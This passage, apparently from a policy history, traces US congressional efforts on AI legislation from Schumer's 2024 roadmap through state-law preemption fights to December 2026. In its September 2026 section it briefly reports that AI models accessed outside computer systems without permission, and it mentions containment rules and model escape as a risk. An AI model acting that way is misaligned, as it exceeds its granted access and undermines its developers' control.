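Kak and her colleague Sarah Myers West explained their objection at more length in a collection of responses, Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024). They called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They also feared that the $32 billion would go to the few companies that own the data centres. Wiley welcomed the roadmap as a first small step and approved of its support for limits on data collection, but thought its emphasis on innovation overshadowed the harm AI might do in housing, health care and criminal justice.

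The forums did delay legislation, although there is little evidence that anyone meant them as a stalling tactic. Only Schumer, as majority leader, could promise a bill time on the floor, so for most of a year other senators had a good reason to wait until he had finished. Committees could still act without him, as Blumenthal and Hawley did.

The harshest response was Fight for the Future's *Schumer's new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman*, in which Evan Greer complained that the roadmap had almost nothing on policing, immigration or workers' rights and no serious discussion of open-source AI. She was right about open source, which gets a single recommendation asking committees to study it. The title is less convincing, because the roadmap leaves out the licensing that Altman wanted. The roadmap is much closer to the position of IBM, whose chief executive, Krishna, praised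 it and said the company would help "bring this roadmap to life". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that it did not call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency".

Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had attended the forum on innovation, thought this praise was revealing, because the loudest supporters were those who stood to gain most from inaction. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected from the opposite direction. He liked the plans for training and for measuring AI's effect on the economy, but regarded export controls and secrecy rules modelled on nuclear weapons as answers to imaginary apocalypses. The Center for AI Policy, which works on catastrophic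 risks, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap "has no destination".

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made probably the most useful criticism of the roadmap. She wrote that it starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end, "whittled down by compromise". Senators normally begin with more than they expect to get and trade some of it for votes, but the working group made its concessions before any committee had started to bargain.

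Schumer's defence was that committees do the legislating, and he told the Senate that separate bills could move when they were ready, without waiting for the rest. Beyer and others had taken the same approach with narrow bills in 2023. Separate bills give up the trades a large bill makes possible, in which a senator who wants research money has to accept some rules to get it. But the large privacy bill had offered plenty of trades and still failed. Separate bills were worth trying, and Schumer hoped to see legislation pass by the end of the year, which gave a date by which to judge them.

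### What became of the bills

Policy analysts and some congressional aides doubted that Congress could pass significant AI rules in an election year, according to ABC 17 News' *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI*. Any bill would also have to pass the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had set up his own AI task force in February. Schumer said he planned to meet with Johnson.

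Three election bills made the most early progress. The Senate Rules Committee took them up on the day the roadmap came out, and Schumer joined the session to support them. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned deceptive AI-generated audio and video of federal candidates. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required disclaimers on political advertisements made largely with AI. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have required only that the federal government issue guidance to election officials. All three had sponsors from both parties, and the committee approved them. As Fortune noted, they still had to pass the full Senate and the House.

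None of the bills became law before the November election, and they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The election deadline mattered because Schumer himself had warned that AI could "totally discredit" the election system in 2024. The bills failed even though they had bipartisan sponsors and a committee's approval, and Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule.

The CREATE AI Act should have been even easier to pass, because it regulated nobody. It would have established a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared cloud service giving researchers free or cheap access to computing power and data that otherwise only large companies can afford. According to DLA Piper's *Senate unveils long anticipated AI roadmap* (2024), Heinrich introduced the bill in July 2023 with Young, Rounds and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, so three of the four senators who wrote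 the roadmap were recommending their own bill. It did not become law in that Congress either. The National Science Foundation had opened a pilot version of the service in January 2024, using powers it already had.

The Future of AI Innovation Act went further than the others and has lasted the longest. Young and Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced it in 2024. It would have established in law the AI Safety Institute, a new office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tested advanced models and drew up voluntary guidelines. The bill also provided for prize competitions, public datasets and test facilities run with the national laboratories. More than 45 companies, technology organisations and AI safety groups urged its passage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global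 AI Innovation*.

After the committee approved the bill, its sponsors hoped to attach it to must-pass legislation. The Washington law firm Steptoe had already predicted, in *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap*, that no AI provision of major consequence would get into the year's big packages, because members would not risk a carefully negotiated deal for it. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, the annual defence bill did go ahead without the AI bill after a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, pushed back.

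Without a statute, the institute depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the Commerce Department. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to mark the administration's shift from safety toward faster growth. Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026, using the new name. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) presents the new version as reflecting Trump's AI Action Plan.

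The sponsors' 2024 and 2026 announcements are similar, with a few changes. In 2024 the sponsors said the bill would promote partnerships among government, business, academia and civil society, and in 2026 they left out civil society. They first promised "rigorous testing" of advanced models by the institute, and later promised benchmarks, evaluations and documentation standards, along with facilities where companies can assess their own systems. Young's statement of his priorities changed from AI that reflects "our democratic values" to AI that reflects "American values". The standards were voluntary in both versions, so companies would not have had to follow them even if Congress had passed the bill at the first attempt.

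The revised bill went back to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs, and PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still listed it there in July.

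## Congress and AI law in 2025 and 2026

After two years of asking Washington to regulate them, AI companies began asking for less regulation. The New York Times described the change in March 2025 in *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*. Meta, Google, OpenAI and others wanted the new Trump administration to block state AI laws and declare it legal for them to train their models on copyrighted material. They also asked for federal data, easier access to energy, tax breaks and grants. According to the article, Trump had made the shift possible by treating AI as the country's best means of outpacing China.

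The newspaper had a direct interest in one of these requests because it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. In September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in the case, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Congress spent most of its effort on the request about state laws. It had passed no general rules for AI, so the states had written their own. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) cited Stanford researchers' count of 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016. Members who had spent 2023 discussing what a federal law should contain now had to decide whether to stop the states from passing AI laws.

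### The moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI regulation, with a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Using a budget bill let them avoid the filibuster, but the moratorium had to be linked to federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied it to a programme that funds internet access in underserved areas. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, states that kept regulating AI would lose access to $500 million in new broadband money. A state that took any of the new money and then broke the moratorium risked losing its whole share of a $42.5 billion fund. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

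The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta were early and aggressive supporters of a moratorium, and much of the industry followed them. They mainly argued that a company selling one product nationwide should not have to satisfy fifty different laws. In the R Street Institute's *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank, cited Colorado's consumer protection law and New York's RAISE Act as examples of costly state mandates. He would have preferred outright federal preemption.

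The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with a federal rule, unlike ordinary preemption. State legislators could therefore object to it even if they thought fifty state laws were too many, and many did. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists legislators from all fifty states among the opponents, along with 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

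Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws. Maria Cantwell thought the exemptions protected nobody. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes her calling the revised text "Section 230 on steroids", meaning a broader shield against lawsuits than websites already have. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

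The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike the provision a day after defending it. Because the Republican majority was slim and the Democrats were united, a few Republican defections were enough to defeat the moratorium. Once it was sure to lose, senators had little reason to go on record in its favour. According to a footnote in AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, Cecilia Kang wrote the Times's report on the vote, and the report's headline called the defeat a blow to the tech industry.

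Some campaigners hoped that Congress would now write federal rules. But advocates quoted in Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) correctly expected another attempt to preempt state AI laws.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump urged Congress to block state AI laws, in the annual defence bill or a separate one. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort to include the measure in the defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The supporters' one concession since the summer was that some drafts in circulation would have replaced the state laws with a narrow set of federal standards, Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported.

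Republicans again disagreed about preemption. In a news report that the blog intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said preemption took away his state's sovereignty and that "sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters". In Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025), Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said preemption's backers wanted to ban state action and leave everyone waiting on Congress. Bores was running for Congress, and Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was spending against him.

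On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the preemption provision, Bloomberg Government reported, though he was still looking for another one. Preemption had lost 99–1 five months earlier, and adding such an unpopular measure would have put the must-pass defence bill at risk.

Nine days later Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, with Cruz and Sacks beside him. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, quoted the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws and to withhold some leftover broadband money from states that had them, which revived part of Cruz's plan without a vote.

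An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The administration could make regulation more expensive for a state, and perhaps discourage a cautious legislature, but the state laws stayed in force. WLF, which favoured a national standard, concluded that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise.

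### The White House framework of March 2026

Trump's order had also called for a proposal to Congress. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, produced it on 20 March 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) describes a four-page document with 27 recommendations. The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to rely on existing agencies for oversight. Its priorities included child safety, creators, censorship and competitiveness.

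The companies got less on copyright than they had sought a year earlier. The White House wanted the courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted works was legal, and told Congress not to interfere, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) noted that the framework gave no details on how to turn its proposals into legislation. The Senate's 2024 roadmap had the same weakness. The framework's most important word was "undue," which each side could interpret as it liked. A governor might think it covered a few badly written laws, while an investor might think it covered nearly all of them.

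The White House had not written a detailed proposal, but in June two House members released one. The draft Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

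The draft was still a better deal for the states than the moratorium had been. Within a year, the proposed period had fallen from ten years to three, and states would now get a federal framework in exchange. A time limit also gives the industry a reason to negotiate again when it expires. But party leaders showed little interest in the proposal, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

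### What Congress did pass

Congress passed one law on a specific harm from AI. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Cruz sponsored the act in the Senate. His proposed moratorium on state AI restrictions failed about six weeks after Trump signed it.

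It is the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective survey that the law firm updated in June. Some other measures had passed one chamber, but most had only been introduced.

| Measure | Main effect | Status in the June 2026 tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Criminalises publishing sexual images without consent and requires platforms to remove them | Law since 19 May 2025 |
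| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Requires chatbots to tell children that they are not human, among other online protections | Passed the House |
| AI for Main Street Act | Has small business centres train firms to evaluate and use AI | Passed the House, January 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Requires chatbots to check users' ages and make disclosures | Introduced |
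| NO FAKES Act | Gives people rights over copies of their voice and likeness | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Makes developers and deployers liable for harm from their systems | Introduced |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Protects people against algorithmic discrimination and lets them sue | Introduced |

The Take It Down Act was easier to pass than a general AI law. The victims it protected were easy to identify, many of them were teenagers, and hardly anyone would publicly defend the conduct it banned. Congress did not have to define a dangerous model, create a regulator or decide what would happen to state law. Companies that already removed abusive images had little to lose by supporting it. Civil liberties groups warned that people would misuse the 48-hour rule to get lawful speech taken down, but they persuaded very few members, and the House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

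Congress also has fewer experts to write anything more ambitious. In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026) reports that committees employ just over half as many staff as they did at their peak in the early 1990s. She argues that this leads to narrow, uncontroversial provisions that members can attach to a larger bill, and to texts that lobbyists heavily influence or write. Her explanation fits the small measures that passed, but the 2022 privacy bill failed despite having a complete text and broad committee support.

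A narrow subject isn't enough by itself to get an AI bill through Congress. The NO FAKES Act also deals with one harm, but it had divided actors and film studios since 2023. A proposed ban on deceptive AI videos of federal candidates failed in 2024 and has been reintroduced but, like the NO FAKES Act, has gone no further. It would restrict political speech, including the campaign ads of the members of Congress voting on it. The Take It Down Act had no comparable group of opponents.

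### September 2026

Pressure on Congress rose sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Developers disclosed further cases in which their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September.

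The executives were asking for regulation, as they had in 2023, but Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate. Most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until Congress passed safeguards. Johnson said that companies wanting to slow down should do so and "don't need the government to tell them", NPR reported. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called on Congress to act immediately.

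Johnson's answer overlooks each company's stated reason for not slowing down alone, that its rivals would carry on. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law. Within days of Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on those grounds. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into the defence bill. A coordinated slowdown therefore probably needs some help from government, even if every company wants it.

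In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of measures in the House and Senate that would either regulate the AI industry or help it grow. They included the Blumenthal–Hawley bill on federal testing and the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced models, was another main contender. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add containment requirements to keep a model inside the systems its developer controls. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, traced his proposal to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

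On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further with a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A week earlier, Steve Bannon, a Trump adviser who agrees with Sanders on very little, had called for restrictions at a Washington event where Sanders also appeared.

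None of this produced a law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking usually requires unanimous consent, so one senator's objection can block it. By the end of the month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election concerned the cost of electricity for data centres, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

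Preemption was still an obstacle. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, had predicted in March that it would be among the hardest issues. In NPR's report, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, credited Texas, Florida and Utah with holding companies accountable while Congress did nothing. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress complained that Democratic states were setting a national standard by default. Both had a point, and because their disagreement crosses party lines, it is hard to count votes for any compromise. Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they expected to control at least one chamber in January and could hope for a better deal then.

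### The accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The White House filled some of the gap with a voluntary agreement, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

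These commitments are useful, especially the outside auditing, which goes beyond the public testing that companies agreed to at the White House in May 2023. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces only embarrassment, whereas the Blumenthal–Hawley bill would impose daily fines. The accord also applies only to its signatories. It is roughly the self-regulation that Johnson had asked the laboratories for.

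Anthropic wrote its own bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the bill would have outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess the most advanced models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

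The licensing plans of 2023 put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to show a court that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, and the model would stay on sale if the evidence was uncertain. Going through a court does protect companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated regulator. Anthropic had some reason to fear one, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for a risk that even specialists find hard to predict.

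The draft would also have preempted some state laws, including SB 53, California's law requiring transparency from developers of the most advanced models. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI argued that the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than under current law. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company would change the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

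The states had kept passing laws throughout. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, the same kind of outside checking that Anthropic proposed to organise nationally. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want preemption and the state's members of Congress another law to defend.

### December 2026

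On 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). The question combined AI with data centres, and people who object to a data centre near their home may have no opinion on licensing AI models. A CBS poll found large majorities against having a data centre built in their community.

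The new Congress will meet in January 2027 with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senate Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed an AI bill, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican House members to override the veto. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate the AI companies, which they can do without 60 votes or the president's signature.

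The Democrats had not decided how to handle AI legislation either. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee on AI. Schumer, who ran his own AI forums in 2023, had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

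The old Congress still had a defence bill to finish. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. A Times investigation published on 7 November found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them, and that some of the companies had ties to suppliers of China's military. Members of both parties then sought to add stricter controls on AI chip exports to the bill. Department records released later in November showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, none of which had shipped by May.

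Chip controls suit the defence bill better than preemption did, because they concern national security and do not override state law. At the start of December, Congress had not decided whether to include the controls. Any AI bill, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets.
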